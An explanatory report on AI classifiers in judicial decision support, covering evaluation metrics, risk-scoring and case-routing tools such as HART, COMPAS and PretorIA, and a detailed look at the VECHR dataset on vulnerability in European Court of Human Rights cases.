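# AI classifiers in judicial decision support: equal treatment, explanation and bias

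## What is a court classifier, and what standards is it held to?

A classifier is a computer model that learns from examples people have categorised, then assigns new items to one or more of those categories. Spam filters work this way. In law, the items are defendants, applications, judgments or passages of text, and the categories might be "high risk", "claimant wins" or "eviction case". When a court uses a classifier for decision support, a judge or court officer still makes the decision, and sees the model's output alongside the rest of the file. Because that output can affect someone's liberty, home or job, lawyers expect more of a court classifier than of a spam filter. The parties should receive equal treatment, the result should come with a justification and an explanation, and the process should be free from bias.

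### Training and use

Suppose a court registry wants to identify incoming cases about conditions of detention. Lawyers first label several thousand past cases as "detention" or "other". The developers then choose which properties, called features, will describe each case to the machine. For a text, the simplest features are the words it contains and how often each occurs; newer language models convert whole passages into long lists of numbers. A learning algorithm then searches for a way of combining the features that reproduces the lawyers' labels with few mistakes. *Machine Decisions and Human Consequences* (Scantamburlo, Charlesworth and Cristianini, 2018) explains that the designers choose the features, the categories and the general family of functions, but the algorithm derives the decision rule from the data.

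Many classifiers handle a new case in two steps. The model computes a score, say 0.62 for "detention", then compares it with a threshold that the developers fixed beforehand. If the score is above the threshold, the model flags the case. The score resembles a probability but need not be one. Lowering the threshold catches more detention cases but also raises more false alarms. Choosing a threshold therefore requires deciding whether a missed detention case or a false alarm is worse, which is not a technical question.

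Durham Constabulary and Cambridge University launched the Harm Assessment Risk Tool (HART) in 2017 to support English police officers in custody decisions. HART sorts people under arrest by their risk of reoffending. Its developers called it a "dangerous error" to rate a future serious offender too low and a "cautious error" to rate a harmless person too high. Senior police officers helped decide how much weight to give each error before the model was built, and HART makes roughly two cautious errors for each dangerous one. The software therefore includes a policy decision about how many people the police may treat as riskier than they are.

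Developers test a classifier on cases held out of the training data, because a model can fit the quirks of its training examples and then fail on new cases. HART's developers trained it on 104,000 custody events from 2008 to 2012, and a later study tested it on 14,882 events from 2013. A good test result carries over to future cases only if those cases arise in the same way as the test cases, because classifiers work by correlation. Scantamburlo and colleagues imagine a pregnancy test that searches a person's email for phrases such as "morning sickness". It might work tolerably well in the general population but fail entirely on medical students.

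### Four tasks

People use the word "prediction" loosely for several jobs that a legal classifier can do. These jobs differ in what makes an answer right.

Risk scoring predicts what a person will do. HART feeds 34 features, including age, gender, postcode and offending history, to 509 decision trees, which are chains of if-then questions. Each tree casts one vote for high risk (a serious new offence within two years), moderate risk (a less serious one) or low risk (none), and HART outputs the category with the most votes. A prediction can be checked only after two years, and only for people whom the police released, because nobody can observe whether a person who stayed in custody would have offended outside it.

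Outcome prediction concerns what a court will decide. In *The CLC-UKET Dataset* (2024), a study of the UK Employment Tribunal, the model receives the facts and the claims and returns one of four labels: the claimant wins, loses, partly wins, or "other". The study calls this task prediction because explicit information about the outcome was deliberately removed from the input. However, *Legal Judgment Prediction* (Medvedeva and McBride, 2023) surveyed more than 150 papers in the field and concluded that only about 7 per cent of them actually predict court decisions. *The Ethics of Automating Legal Actors* (Valvoda, Thompson and colleagues, 2024) observes that a model trained on judgments is a model of judges, which is not quite the same as a model of the law.

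Sorting, or routing, means identifying what kind of case a document belongs to. In *Automatically Identifying Eviction Cases and Outcomes Within Case Law of Dutch Courts*, Medvedeva, Dam and colleagues ran one experiment to find the eviction cases among published Dutch judgments and another to identify how those cases ended. Neither experiment was a forecast, since the judgments already existed. In *Promises and pitfalls of artificial intelligence for legal applications*, Kapoor, Henderson and Narayanan (2024) consider this kind of work comparatively easy to evaluate, because lawyers can usually agree on the correct category and the model is given the relevant information. Lawyers agree less when a case touches several areas of law.

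Marking legally relevant facts is a finer-grained task. In *VECHR*, Xu, Staufer and colleagues (2023) trained models to identify, from the facts of human rights cases, which types of vulnerability the court had relied on in its reasoning, such as being under state control or seeking asylum. An applicant marked as vulnerable can still lose the case. The correct label is an expert's reading of the judgment, and experts can differ.

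### The European Court of Human Rights

The court in that last example sits in Strasbourg and decides complaints that a state has breached the Council of Europe's *Convention for the Protection of Human Rights and Fundamental Freedoms* (1950). The Council of Europe is an organisation of 46 states, separate from the European Union. Any person, group of individuals or non-governmental organisation claiming to be the victim of a violation may apply, and states may bring cases against one another. The respondent is always a state that has ratified the Convention, so nobody can sue an employer or a software company there. According to the Court's guide, *The ECHR in 50 questions*, applicants must first take their case through the courts of the country they are complaining about, which need not be their own, and then apply within four months of the last decision. A judgment that finds a violation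 binds the state.

Three of the Convention's articles matter most for classifiers. Article 3 prohibits torture and inhuman or degrading treatment or punishment, and states may not suspend it even in wartime. Article 6 entitles people to a fair and public hearing, within a reasonable time, before an independent and impartial tribunal when a court decides their civil rights or a criminal charge against them. Article 14 forbids discrimination on grounds such as sex, race, language, religion or national origin, but only in relation to the rights the Convention sets out, so applicants invoke it together with another article. Because Article 6 binds states, a person who believes software made a national trial unfair can eventually bring that complaint to Strasbourg.

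The Court allocated 31,800 new applications in 2025. It earmarked 22,750 for a single judge as likely to be inadmissible and 9,050 for panels of three or more judges (*Analysis of statistics 2025*, 2026). The backlog stood at 59,800 applications by 31 October 2026 (*Statistics 1/1-31/10/2026*, 2026).

Researchers get their texts from HUDOC, the Court's public database. It holds judgments, decisions, advisory opinions, legal summaries and "communicated cases", which are applications that the Court has notified to the respondent government but not yet decided. The Court's page on the *HUDOC database* notes that decisions by single judges are not published. Single judges disposed of 71 per cent of the applications decided in 2025 (27,488 of 38,573). A model trained on HUDOC therefore learns from the minority of complaints that passed the first screening. An older version of the Court's *HUDOC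 FAQ* directs readers elsewhere for statistics and says that the database "is not intended for such research".

### Counting errors

Accuracy, the share of a classifier's answers that are correct, is the obvious measure of its performance, but it is misleading when one answer is much more common than the others. According to the Council of Europe's *The European Court of Human Rights publishes its annual report*, the Court found a violation in 816 of the 914 judgments it delivered in 2025. A program that always answered "violation" would have been right in 89 per cent of them.

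Researchers count different kinds of result separately. A true positive is a case that the model flags correctly, a false positive is one it flags wrongly, and a false negative is one it should have flagged but didn't. Precision is the share of flagged cases that belong to the category. When it is low, false positives waste a court officer's time or burden people wrongly. Recall is the share of cases in the category that the model finds, so low recall means that people go unnoticed. The F1 score combines precision and recall as 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), which stays low if either one is low.

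With several categories, F1 is usually averaged in one of two ways. Macro-F1 is the mean of the categories' F1 scores, so every category counts equally. Micro-F1 is a single F1 computed from the pooled counts of all categories, so common categories dominate. The choice can completely change how good a model appears. Suppose a model handles a common category fairly well but never predicts a rare category that has three cases. Its F1 for the rare category is zero, so with only these two categories, its macro-F1 is half its F1 for the common category, while its micro-F1 is only slightly below it.

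| Category | True positives | False alarms | Misses | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common | 25 | 10 | 8 | 0.71 | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| Rare | 0 | 0 | 3 | undefined | 0 | 0 |
| Pooled | 25 | 10 | 11 | 0.71 | 0.69 | 0.70 |

Micro-F1 is 0.70, which looks respectable, but macro-F1 is the average of 0.74 and 0, or 0.37. A court that saw only the 0.70 would not know that the model misclassifies everyone in the rare group. Real systems can show the same gap. In *Discrete Diffusion Language Models Are Training-Free Multi-Label Classifiers* (2026), one method for labelling Reuters news stories reached a micro-F1 of 41.6 out of 100 but a macro-F1 of only 10.9, because it always chose the same common label.

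Macro-F1 also has a weakness, which *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score* (2014) analyses. Suppose the test set in the example contains 100 cases, and the developers lower the threshold for the rare category until the model flags every case. It then finds the three rare cases but also raises 97 false alarms. The flag carries no information, yet macro-F1 rises from 0.37 to 0.40, while micro-F1 falls to 0.33. When a model cannot recognise a rare category, tuning for macro-F1 pushes it to flag every case and tuning for micro-F1 pushes it to flag none, so neither average can replace the figures for each category.

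All these scores assume the human labels are correct, so it matters how much the labellers agree. Kappa measures agreement beyond chance as (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement). *Inter-Coder Agreement in One-to-Many Classification* shows how to derive the chance term from how often each person uses each category. Suppose two lawyers read the same 100 cases and each marks ten as involving a vulnerable applicant. Four cases are marked by both lawyers and 84 by neither, so they agree on 88. Two people who each marked ten cases at random would agree on about 82 (0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.82). Kappa is therefore (0.88 − 0.82) ÷ (1 − 0.82), or about 0.33.

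A kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means full agreement. By a widely used convention, values from 0.21 to 0.40 are "fair" and those from 0.61 to 0.80 are "substantial". *Classification and treatment of proximal humerus fractures*, an orthopaedic study that uses these bands, acknowledges that they are arbitrary. Researchers also use kappa to compare a model with an expert. If the experts agree only weakly with each other, a model that closely matches one of them has mostly learned that expert's habits.

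### Three demands

Error counts measure how often a model is wrong, not whether a court may properly rely on it. Surden (2019), in *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence in Law*, asks how society can preserve core legal values as AI enters the legal system. These values include equal treatment under the law, public and unbiased adjudication by independent judges, justification and explanation of outcomes, the ability to appeal, due process, transparency, access to justice, and efficiency. Surden expects AI to strengthen some of these values and weaken others, or to alter the balance between them. For example, a quick tool whose output nobody can explain would improve efficiency but weaken justification. Xu and colleagues, citing Surden, name three values in their ethics statement: equal treatment, justification and explanation of outcomes, and freedom from bias. This shorter list omits much,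 notably appeal and access to justice, but it suits classifiers because researchers can test a model against each item.

Equal treatment comes first because courts apply general rules. If two cases do not differ in any way the law recognises but receive different results, the rule has not governed the outcome. Winter, who compares human with artificial judging, counts equal treatment of citizens among three pillars of liberal democracy, along with transparency and judicial independence. Running the same computation on everyone does not guarantee equal treatment. In the worked example, the classifier identifies three quarters of the people in the common category and none in the rare one. There are several rival mathematical definitions of equality, and it is disputed whether equality requires equal error rates across groups or some other kind of parity.

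The demand for reasons is very old. *The Rule of Algorithm and the Rule of Law* (Tasioulas, 2024) opens with a passage from Plato's *Laws* about doctors who treat slaves without explaining the illness or listening to the patient. A court that ruled this way might still reach correct results, but the losing party could not check them, contest them or learn what to do differently. Article 45 of the Convention requires the Strasbourg Court to give reasons for its judgments and its decisions on admissibility. An explanation of a classifier's output states what produced it, for instance that a certain postcode raised the score. This differs from a justification, which gives a ground that the law accepts, and a postcode will rarely be one.

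Freedom from bias follows from the right to an impartial tribunal. In a handbook on human rights and AI, the Council of Europe summarises the Strasbourg test as requiring that judges be free of personal prejudice and that the tribunal offer enough guarantees to exclude legitimate doubt about its impartiality. This differs from equal treatment, because a tribunal that favoured the government in every case would treat all applicants alike and still be biased. The handbook adds that judges may find bias in software hard to notice, because people tend to assume that mathematics is neutral. The word "bias" can also cause confusion. Scantamburlo and colleagues point out that in machine learning it can mean a built-in preference for one kind of solution, such as simple rules over complicated ones, and that no system can learn from a limited set of examples without some such preference. A lawyer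 may therefore see a ground of appeal in an engineer's report that a model has a bias, even when the engineer is describing sound design.

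## Which classifiers do courts use today?

Most of the AI that courts use today does office work, such as transcribing hearings, scheduling them and removing names from judgments. Tools that sort cases or people are less common. The fullest recent inventory, *Artificial intelligence & justice* (Sargeant, 2026), a review for the Nuffield Foundation, identified 45 AI tools in or around the UK justice system, mostly leaving out criminal justice. Twenty-seven were live, 12 were pilots and six were exploratory. Only seven had a public evaluation. A trial of one more was under way, and the other 37 had neither.

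Some developers may have run internal tests without publishing them. The seven published evaluations are not very independent, because government teams assessed government tools in three of them and a vendor commissioned a fourth. Sargeant found no UK study of what happened to people whose legal problem went through an AI-assisted process.

### Routing and administration

Twelve of the 45 tools serve courts and tribunals, and only judges, staff and other professionals see their output. ListAssist, a live machine-learning tool, helps schedule hearings in several jurisdictions. A pilot tool processes court forms, and Scottish courts use software that extracts data from writs, the documents that open a case. Of the twelve, only an "eDiscovery" tool has a published evaluation. It uses technology-assisted review, in which software learns from lawyers' choices which documents are relevant to a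 dispute and searches for similar ones. The evaluation was a survey of users, which can show whether they find the tool helpful but is a poor measure of how many relevant documents it misses.

HMCTS (2026), the courts service of England and Wales, says it is exploring AI for transcription, case summaries, search and anonymisation, and promises that AI will not replace judicial decisions.

Smart Assist, a tool from the Australian legal charity Justice Connect, is a better-tested example of routing. It predicts the area of law for each request for free legal help so that the request reaches the right team. Sargeant reports a 2021 study in which the model reached an F1 of 0.671 overall, but nine areas of law scored too low for operational use, including privacy and native title (Indigenous land rights). The weakest areas usually had the fewest training examples. The model also performed worse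 for older people. A court registry that routed cases this way could expect similar trouble with its rarer kinds of case.

### PretorIA and the selection of tutelas

Colombia's Constitutional Court uses software in work more directly tied to protecting rights. A tutela is a petition asking a judge to protect a fundamental right. Any judge can hear one and must decide within ten days. Every decision then goes to the Constitutional Court, which chooses a few for review. The Court received 620,242 tutela files in 2019 and issued 404 rulings on tutelas, about one for every 1,500 files, although one ruling can resolve several cases. Universidad del Rosario's *La IA solo debe apoyar las decisiones judiciales, no sustituirlas* (2026) cites the Court's president as saying that up to 5,000 files were arriving each day by February 2026.

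Two justices, drawn by lot each month, select the cases. They cannot read everything, so law-student interns summarise cases that look worth considering, and a unit with a member from each justice's office supervises the interns. Citizens can also ask the two justices to consider a case. If the justices pass it over, another justice or one of three public authorities, including the Ombudsman, has 15 days to ask them to reconsider. Reasons for choosing a case include a novel legal question and the urgency of protecting a right. The Court added such criteria to its rules in 2015, following allegations that a justice had taken bribes to influence selection. Nobody has a right to have their case selected, and the parties cannot appeal.

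PretorIA helps with the first sift of cases. *PretorIA and automating the processing of human rights cases* (Saavedra and Upegui, 2021) describes the system as of late 2020, drawing on official documents and an interview with the Court's technical team. The software checks the text of lower judges' decisions, some of them scanned from paper, for categories that the Court's staff have defined. It then produces a sheet listing the categories found, lets staff search by category or keyword, and compiles statistics, but it does not recommend cases.

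In 2020 PretorIA assigned categories using rules that people had written by hand, rather than a model that learns from labelled examples. The Buenos Aires university laboratory that developed it nevertheless advertised it as "supervised machine learning". One of its rules might assign a category if one pattern of words appears together with a second, or if a third is absent. Court staff can trace any label to the rule that produced it, but such rules take experts a lot of time to write and test, and they may miss a familiar problem that a judge phrases in an unfamiliar way.

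The first categories concerned the right to health. When the developers handed over the system, their training sessions covered rules for identifying the lower judge's decision and for a category called "excluded from health". In December 2020 the Court was still deciding which categories to use. The work is similar to marking vulnerability in Strasbourg cases, since a tutela may be selected because the petitioner belongs to a group under special legal protection.

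PretorIA is now in daily use and handles about 4,500 cases a day, according to the Oxford Institute of Technology and Justice's country profile *Colombia* (March 2026). Staff still review each case individually and select cases by hand. The profile describes PretorIA as "a trained search engine rather than a decision-maker", which leaves unclear whether the Court has since replaced the handwritten rules with a learned model.

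The figure most often cited for PretorIA is a reduction from 96 days to two minutes. It comes from a trial of another system, Prometea, which Buenos Aires prosecutors use. In the trial, held between November 2018 and January 2019, Prometea went through 2,016 Colombian decisions and suggested 32 priority cases in under two minutes. Its developers estimated that this would take a person 96 working days. The laboratory's website later credited PretorIA with the same result, although PretorIA does not suggest cases. The Oxford profile also gives Prometea an accuracy of 96 per cent and lists it as still flagging urgent tutelas, which is hard to reconcile with Saavedra and Upegui's finding that the Colombian system had abandoned Prometea's predictive function. The speed of the trial does not show that Prometea chose the right 32 cases.

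To measure accuracy, the Court's team planned to compare PretorIA's labels with human labels on about 2,500 decisions, and to repeat this with new batches for as long as the system used handwritten rules. Neither Saavedra and Upegui nor the Oxford profile gives a result.

How much this matters depends partly on whether selection is an administrative or a judicial step. Erick Rincón, a law dean at the Universidad del Rosario, which managed the project, says that PretorIA only supports an administrative procedure. The Court's own case law treats selection as a judicial act and expressly not an administrative one. Saavedra and Upegui still see no tangible risk to individual rights, because nobody is entitled to selection and the software labels texts instead of scoring people. Their argument seems right about the labels but is less reassuring about search. If staff look for cases by category,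 a tutela that the rules missed will not appear in the results, and nobody will notice its absence. Individual review guards against this if staff have time to do it properly with thousands of cases arriving each day. A missed case could also affect people other than the petitioner, since the Court sometimes applies a ruling to everyone in the same situation.

### Finding similar cases

Search tools bear more directly on a judgment when judges use them to see how colleagues decided. Terzidou (2022), in *The Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Judiciary*, describes several. The main system in Finland's Anoppi project picks out key words in a legal document and links the document to relevant legislation and case law, to help judges and prosecutors prepare a case. The French justice ministry authorised the development of an algorithm that reads judgments on physical injury and extracts the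 sums that the parties requested and offered and the court awarded. Litigants and judges could then use these sums as a reference in similar cases. Courts in China have adopted systems that compare cases with similar facts to make judgments more consistent. Terzidou notes concerns about the accuracy of these systems, because they rely on general language processing and lack sufficient data.

Any tool that finds similar cases has to treat some features as relevant and ignore others. Two eviction cases may use nearly the same words except for one sentence saying that the tenant has a young child. A judge who receives the first case as a precedent for the second may treat the tenants alike when the law would distinguish between them.

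Prosecutors have comparable software. Colombia's Fiscal Watson, launched in 2018, searches more than 13 million criminal complaints for shared features, such as a suspect's methods or weapon. The Universidad del Rosario found no public statistics on its use or success.

### Risk scores for bail and sentencing

Risk scores bear most directly on the judge's decision, because they make a prediction about the person whose liberty is at stake. The two best-known tools are American. COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions) is a commercial product that estimates the risk of reoffending. The Public Safety Assessment (PSA) informs decisions about release before trial. Risk-scoring tools typically use a short list of recorded facts, such as age, criminal history, pending charges and employment. They do not use race as an input, but whether COMPAS treats Black and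 white defendants equally has long been disputed.

Most of these scores are simple sums. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) conclude in *Man and Machine* that most risk tools in use around the world rest on older statistical methods rather than machine learning. The PSA has nine factors, each with a whole-number weight. The weights seem to be rounded results from logistic regression, a method that estimates how much each factor multiplies the odds of an outcome. If a pending charge doubled the odds of a new arrest, for example, it would be worth two points. An official can add up the points by hand. The score only approximates the underlying model, because the effects of two factors multiply in the regression but their points are added.

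COMPAS is harder to describe because its owner, Equivant, publishes little about how it works. Researchers who tried to reconstruct it found something close to a weighted sum, so courts may be assessing defendants with a simple formula that Equivant keeps secret.

Researchers have tested risk scores far more than any of the tools above. They usually report the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a randomly chosen person who went on to reoffend had a higher score than a randomly chosen person who did not. Random guessing would give an AUC of 0.5 and perfect ranking would give 1. At 0.70, the tool ranks such a pair in the wrong order three times in ten. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite a review of six pretrial tools, including COMPAS and the PSA, with values between 0.64 and 0.73. Another review, of nine sentencing tools, found values from 0.57 to 0.75 in studies of more than 500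 people.

An AUC measures only how well a tool ranks people by risk. It does not show whether, among people assigned a 10 per cent risk, about 10 per cent reoffend. Few studies report this property, called calibration, although a judge who reads a percentage will naturally take it at face value.

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi found only one machine-learning risk tool in real use, at Pennsylvania's parole board. It is a random forest, a model made up of many decision trees. HART, the Durham police tool, is also a random forest and is arguably a second example. Simulations give mixed evidence on whether machine learning predicts crime better than the older formulas. One likely reason is that machine learning helps most with rich data such as text or images, while risk scores are based on only a few facts.

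A third example, Colombia's PRiSMA, is currently suspended. Prosecutors began developing it in 2016 to help them decide whether to request detention before trial. It used machine learning on a database covering six million people with criminal records, and prosecutors received the results as a PDF. The prosecutors' office expected it to cut crimes by repeat offenders by 25 per cent and detention in prison by 36 per cent. The office later suspended the tool because of the high risk of bias, and it was still suspended in March 2026.

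### General-purpose language models

All these systems took specialists months or years to build. Large language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, have removed much of that work. A clerk can describe the categories in ordinary language, paste in a document and ask which ones apply, without providing any training examples. Of the 45 tools in Sargeant's inventory, 28 use a large language model in some form, although most of those 28 draft, search or summarise rather than classify.

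Judges can also use AI tools without any official project, and an inventory of official tools would not include such use. Judges in England and Wales have had access to Microsoft's Copilot Chat since April 2025. That September, a tax tribunal judge disclosed using it to summarise the parties' documents, but not for any evaluation. The Universidad del Rosario reports surveys of Colombian judicial staff in which about a third had used AI tools for work, and 79 to 85 per cent relied on free versions.

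Testing a model requires labelled examples even when training it does not, and a judge improvising with a chatbot is unlikely to have any. Sargeant cites research in which smaller, specialised models did better than general-purpose ones on some legal tasks, though such findings quickly become outdated. A harder problem for courts is that suppliers can change a model without notice, so a court may end up using a different model from the one it tested. Of the 13 tools in the inventory whose model type is disclosed, 11 depend on proprietary general-purpose models.

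## How well can a model recognise vulnerability in human rights cases?

When the Strasbourg Court finds that an applicant is vulnerable, it often relaxes its procedural rules and expects more of the state. Heikkilä notes that many regard *Chapman v the United Kingdom* (2001), in which the Court emphasised the vulnerable position of Roma, as a landmark. The Court has relied on vulnerability in hundreds of cases without defining it, so a model has to learn the concept from labelled cases. In the main published test, from 2023, models did this poorly, though some of their errors may come from the labels.

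### What a finding of vulnerability changes

Heri (2021), in *Responsive Human Rights*, studied the Court's case law on Article 3, the ban on torture and inhuman or degrading treatment, and traced how vulnerability affects each stage of a case. It first matters when an application arrives, because the Court's priority policy, as amended in 2017, put "urgent cases concerning vulnerable applicants" in the top category. Vulnerability can also lead the Court to relax its admissibility rules. The Court let a man apply on behalf of his brother, who had a brain injury from ill-treatment. In *Mocanu v Romania* it excused an applicant who had waited more than ten years to start proceedings, because his vulnerability and feeling of powerlessness explained the delay.

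Once a case is admissible, vulnerability can shift the burden of proof. If a person was under the exclusive control of the authorities, for example, the state has to refute an allegation of ill-treatment. States also owe vulnerable people stricter duties, such as protecting them from private violence and investigating clear signs of abuse even when nobody has complained. Vulnerability can also lower the level of suffering that counts as a breach of Article 3. In *R.R. v Poland*, the authorities failed to give a pregnant woman timely information about the health of her foetus. The Court held that her weeks of uncertainty reached the required level, given her "great vulnerability". Vulnerability can affect compensation as well. The Court awarded a disabled detainee 11,625 euros although he had not asked for compensation.

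The Court does not always accept applications that representatives bring for vulnerable people. In 2014 it allowed a non-governmental organisation to bring a case for Valentin Câmpeanu, a young Roma man with HIV and a profound intellectual disability, who had died. In 2016 it rejected three other such applications, including one about two disabled girls who had died in a care home.

Heri sorted the Court's grounds for finding people vulnerable into eight types, adapting an earlier scheme by the legal scholar Alexandra Timmer. The table lists each type and its number of cases in VECHR, the dataset Xu and colleagues built from this work. A case can have more than one type.

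| Type | People it covers | Cases in VECHR |
|---|---|---|
| State control | Detainees, conscripts, people in state institutions | 358 |
| Dependency | Children, elderly people, people with disabilities | 254 |
| Migration | Asylum seekers facing detention or expulsion | 71 |
| Victimisation | Victims of domestic or sexual abuse or other violations, and people who feel vulnerable | 70 |
| Discrimination | Ethnic, political and religious minorities, LGBTQI people, people with HIV | 34 |
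| Unpopular views | Demonstrators, dissidents, journalists | 33 |
| Reproductive health | People who are pregnant or in precarious reproductive health | 11 |
| Intersecting vulnerabilities | People to whom several grounds apply at once | Omitted |

### Building the dataset

Heri searched HUDOC, the Court's database, for Article 3 cases up to 28 February 2019 that contained words such as "vulnerable" and "vulnerability". The search returned 1,147 results. Xu and colleagues, who include Heri and give the search pattern as "vulne*", kept only the latest document for each case, which left 788. Of these, 402 have at least one of VECHR's seven labels. The other 386 contain the word, but the Court did not rely on it in the relevant sense. For example, the Court may have mentioned only "financial vulnerability", or a party may have used the term rather than the Court.

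The researchers split the 788 cases by date. They trained the models on the 590 cases up to May 2015, tuned them on the next 90, up to September 2016, and tested them on the last 108, up to February 2019. This imitates real use, since a court would apply a model to cases newer than those it was trained on.

To test the models on unfamiliar material, Xu and colleagues added a "challenge" set of 282 judgments from September 2016 to July 2022. These contain the search word but concern other Articles, such as the one on freedom of expression. A former case lawyer at the Court and a law student labelled them. They first practised on Article 3 cases that Heri had already labelled. Each independently labelled the same 20 cases, and agreement between their labels and Heri's was 0.39 on Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two people. After discussing their differences, the pair labelled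 another 20 cases, and agreement rose to 0.64.

That is a decent result for a concept without a definition, but it is based on only 20 cases, all under Article 3. The two annotators split the challenge set and labelled 141 judgments each, so no judgment was labelled twice. The Article 3 labels also come from one person. Xu and colleagues acknowledge this and explain that the workload ruled out more than one annotation per case.

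The 0.64 figure also does not measure how well a human would do at the models' task. The annotators could read the Court's reasoning when deciding what it had relied on, whereas the models received only the facts of the case and had to infer what the Court would make of them. Xu and colleagues did not measure how well an experienced lawyer could do that, so it is hard to know how much of a low score is due to the model.

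### The 2023 results

The models belonged to the BERT family, language models much smaller than those behind today's chatbots. BERT and two versions trained on legal text could process only 512 tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The average case in VECHR has nearly 4,800, so these models processed roughly the first tenth of it. A model called Longformer could process 4,096 tokens. A "hierarchical" model handled longer texts by processing them in chunks of up to 512 tokens and then combining the results.

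Xu and colleagues scored the models on eight categories, namely the seven types and "none". These are the main results, out of 100:

| Model | Article 3, macro-F1 | Article 3, micro-F1 | Other Articles, macro-F1 | Other Articles, micro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 19.0 | 25.1 | 12.8 | 14.6 |
| BERT | 24.3 | 41.8 | 20.5 | 43.5 |
| Longformer | 31.5 | 46.2 | 25.2 | 55.7 |
| Hierarchical | 31.5 | 45.3 | 26.4 | 58.5 |
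| Hierarchical with descriptions | not reported | not reported | 33.1 | 49.6 |

On Article 3 cases, the best macro-F1 was about 31, against 19 for random guessing. Models scored higher when they were given more of the case and when they were trained on legal text. The paper does not give separate scores for each type of vulnerability, so a reader cannot tell whether any model recognised a case about reproductive health, or whether the scores came almost entirely from cases about detainees and children.

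The models also seemed to rely on the wrong parts of the text. In the facts of 40 cases, the former case lawyer marked the passages that indicated each type of vulnerability. The researchers estimated how much each word had contributed to a model's output and compared the most influential words with the lawyer's passages. The best average agreement (kappa) was 0.11, with a standard error of the same size, so it is hard to distinguish from chance.

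On the challenge set, the hierarchical model's macro-F1 fell from about 31 to 26, while the score for random guessing fell slightly more, from 19 to 13. Xu and colleagues attribute such falls to models having learned patterns in the facts instead of the underlying concept. But the lower score for random guessing may also mean that most types of vulnerability were rarer in the new cases, which would make a high macro-F1 harder to reach even for a model that recognises them just as well as before.

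The hierarchical model's micro-F1 rose from 45 on the Article 3 test set to 58 on the challenge set because more of the challenge cases have no vulnerability label. Just over half of them (144 of 282) have none, compared with under a third of the Article 3 test cases. A program that always answered "none" would get a micro-F1 of about 26 on the Article 3 test set. On the challenge set it would give 144 correct answers and 138 wrong ones, and miss about 171 labels, for a micro-F1 of about 48, which is only about ten points below the hierarchical model's score.

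The researchers then gave the model a written description of each type of vulnerability. They adapted a design from *Zero-shot Transfer of Article-aware Legal Outcome Classification* (Santosh, Ichim and Grabmair, 2023), which paired the facts of Strasbourg cases with the text of Convention articles and found that this improved outcome classification slightly but consistently. In the VECHR version, the model answers a separate yes-or-no question for each type. It compares each chunk of the facts with the description and gives more weight to the parts of the description that match. In principle, this helps rare types most, because the description supplies information that a handful of examples cannot.

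Macro-F1 on the challenge set rose to 33, the highest of any model, but micro-F1 fell to just under 50, barely above the score of the program that always outputs "none". Most likely, the model found more of the rare types but raised more false alarms in cases with no vulnerability, although only scores for each type could confirm this.

### Newer models

These figures are now out of date, and no newer model appears to have a published score on VECHR. *Toward Human Rights Benchmarking for LLMs* (2026) lists the dataset among the existing tests of human rights reasoning and describes such tests as scarce compared with those based on domestic law.

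A newer model of the same kind would not necessarily do better. *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques* (2026) reports an experiment on a related task, identifying whether the Court had found a violation. LegalBERT, the 2020 model inside the hierarchical system, still beat ModernBERT, released in 2024. Large language models, however, can process a whole case along with a description of every type of vulnerability, and they are far more capable than anything Xu and colleagues tested. A current one would probably score well above 31, but this is a guess until someone tests it.

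A language model tested on VECHR, whose newest judgments date from 2022, might remember what the Court said about an applicant and appear to have worked it out from the facts. *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026) reports that in early experiments language models had memorised Strasbourg cases, especially famous ones, so it uses a small set of 30 recent cases. To rule out memorisation, researchers would need judgments from after the model's training, and experts to label them.

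### What the label records

A case in VECHR gets a label only if it meets three conditions. Vulnerability must be part of the Strasbourg Court's main legal reasoning, the vulnerable people must be the alleged victims or their children, and the Court itself must consider them vulnerable, regardless of what a national court or one of the parties argued.

"None" therefore means only that the Court did not rely on vulnerability; someone in the case may still have been vulnerable. Heri cites *Merezhnikov v Russia* (2015) among cases about the alleged ill-treatment of detainees. The parties referred to vulnerability but the Court did not, so under these rules the case would get no label. In many similar cases the Court did mention the detainee's vulnerability, and those count as "state control". A model that flagged Merezhnikov as a vulnerable detainee would lose points.

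Two judgments against Malta from 2016 show how arbitrary the difference can be. Both concerned single Somali women who had arrived by sea, had some health problems and complained about conditions in the same detention centre for migrants. The same judges decided the cases a few months apart. In *Abdi Mahamud* the Court treated the applicant as vulnerable and found a violation of Article 3. In *Moxamed Ismaaciil and Abdirahman Warsame* it did not treat the applicants as vulnerable and found no violation. One judge wrote in a separate opinion that the Court had not explained why Abdi Mahamud's health made her particularly vulnerable to the conditions.

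The Court's criteria also vary. It held that a military officer who had suffered sexual harassment at work was not vulnerable, because the situation was not "akin to that of a child". In other cases it has treated an applicant's own feeling of vulnerability as decisive. If two cases have nearly the same facts but different labels, a model that gives them the same label will get one of them wrong. Some errors on VECHR may arise this way, and a better model could avoid them only by learning the Court's inconsistencies.

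The scores also do not measure how often a model would wrongly identify vulnerability in the rest of the Court's caseload, because the dataset includes only cases found by searching for the word "vulnerable" or related words.

Xu and colleagues also dropped the type for intersecting vulnerabilities. They argue that the Court's use of it is unclear, that it has no legal definition, and that leaving it out has a negligible effect, since only 11 of the 59 cases with this label had no other. They suggest representing such cases as combinations of the remaining seven types. Heri had already considered that approach and found it insufficient. Counting a case once under each ground hides how the grounds overlap, and people to whom several grounds apply are more vulnerable than any one ground would make them, so the original coding recorded intersections separately. In a case like Câmpeanu's, "dependency"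 and "discrimination" would both be accurate but would not show that each problem made the other worse.

Some people fall outside the typology. Heri argues that the Court could reasonably recognise vulnerability due to extreme poverty, drug addiction, or homelessness among people who are not asylum seekers, but it has been reluctant to. A model trained on past judgments has no label for these applicants, so it will fail to recognise their vulnerability as consistently as the Court has.

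### A moving target

Of the 590 training cases, 325 (55 per cent) have no vulnerability label, compared with 27 of 90 in the tuning set and 34 of 108 in the test set, or about 30 per cent in each. So when the word appeared in an Article 3 case after mid-2015, it was much more likely to matter to the Court's reasoning than before.

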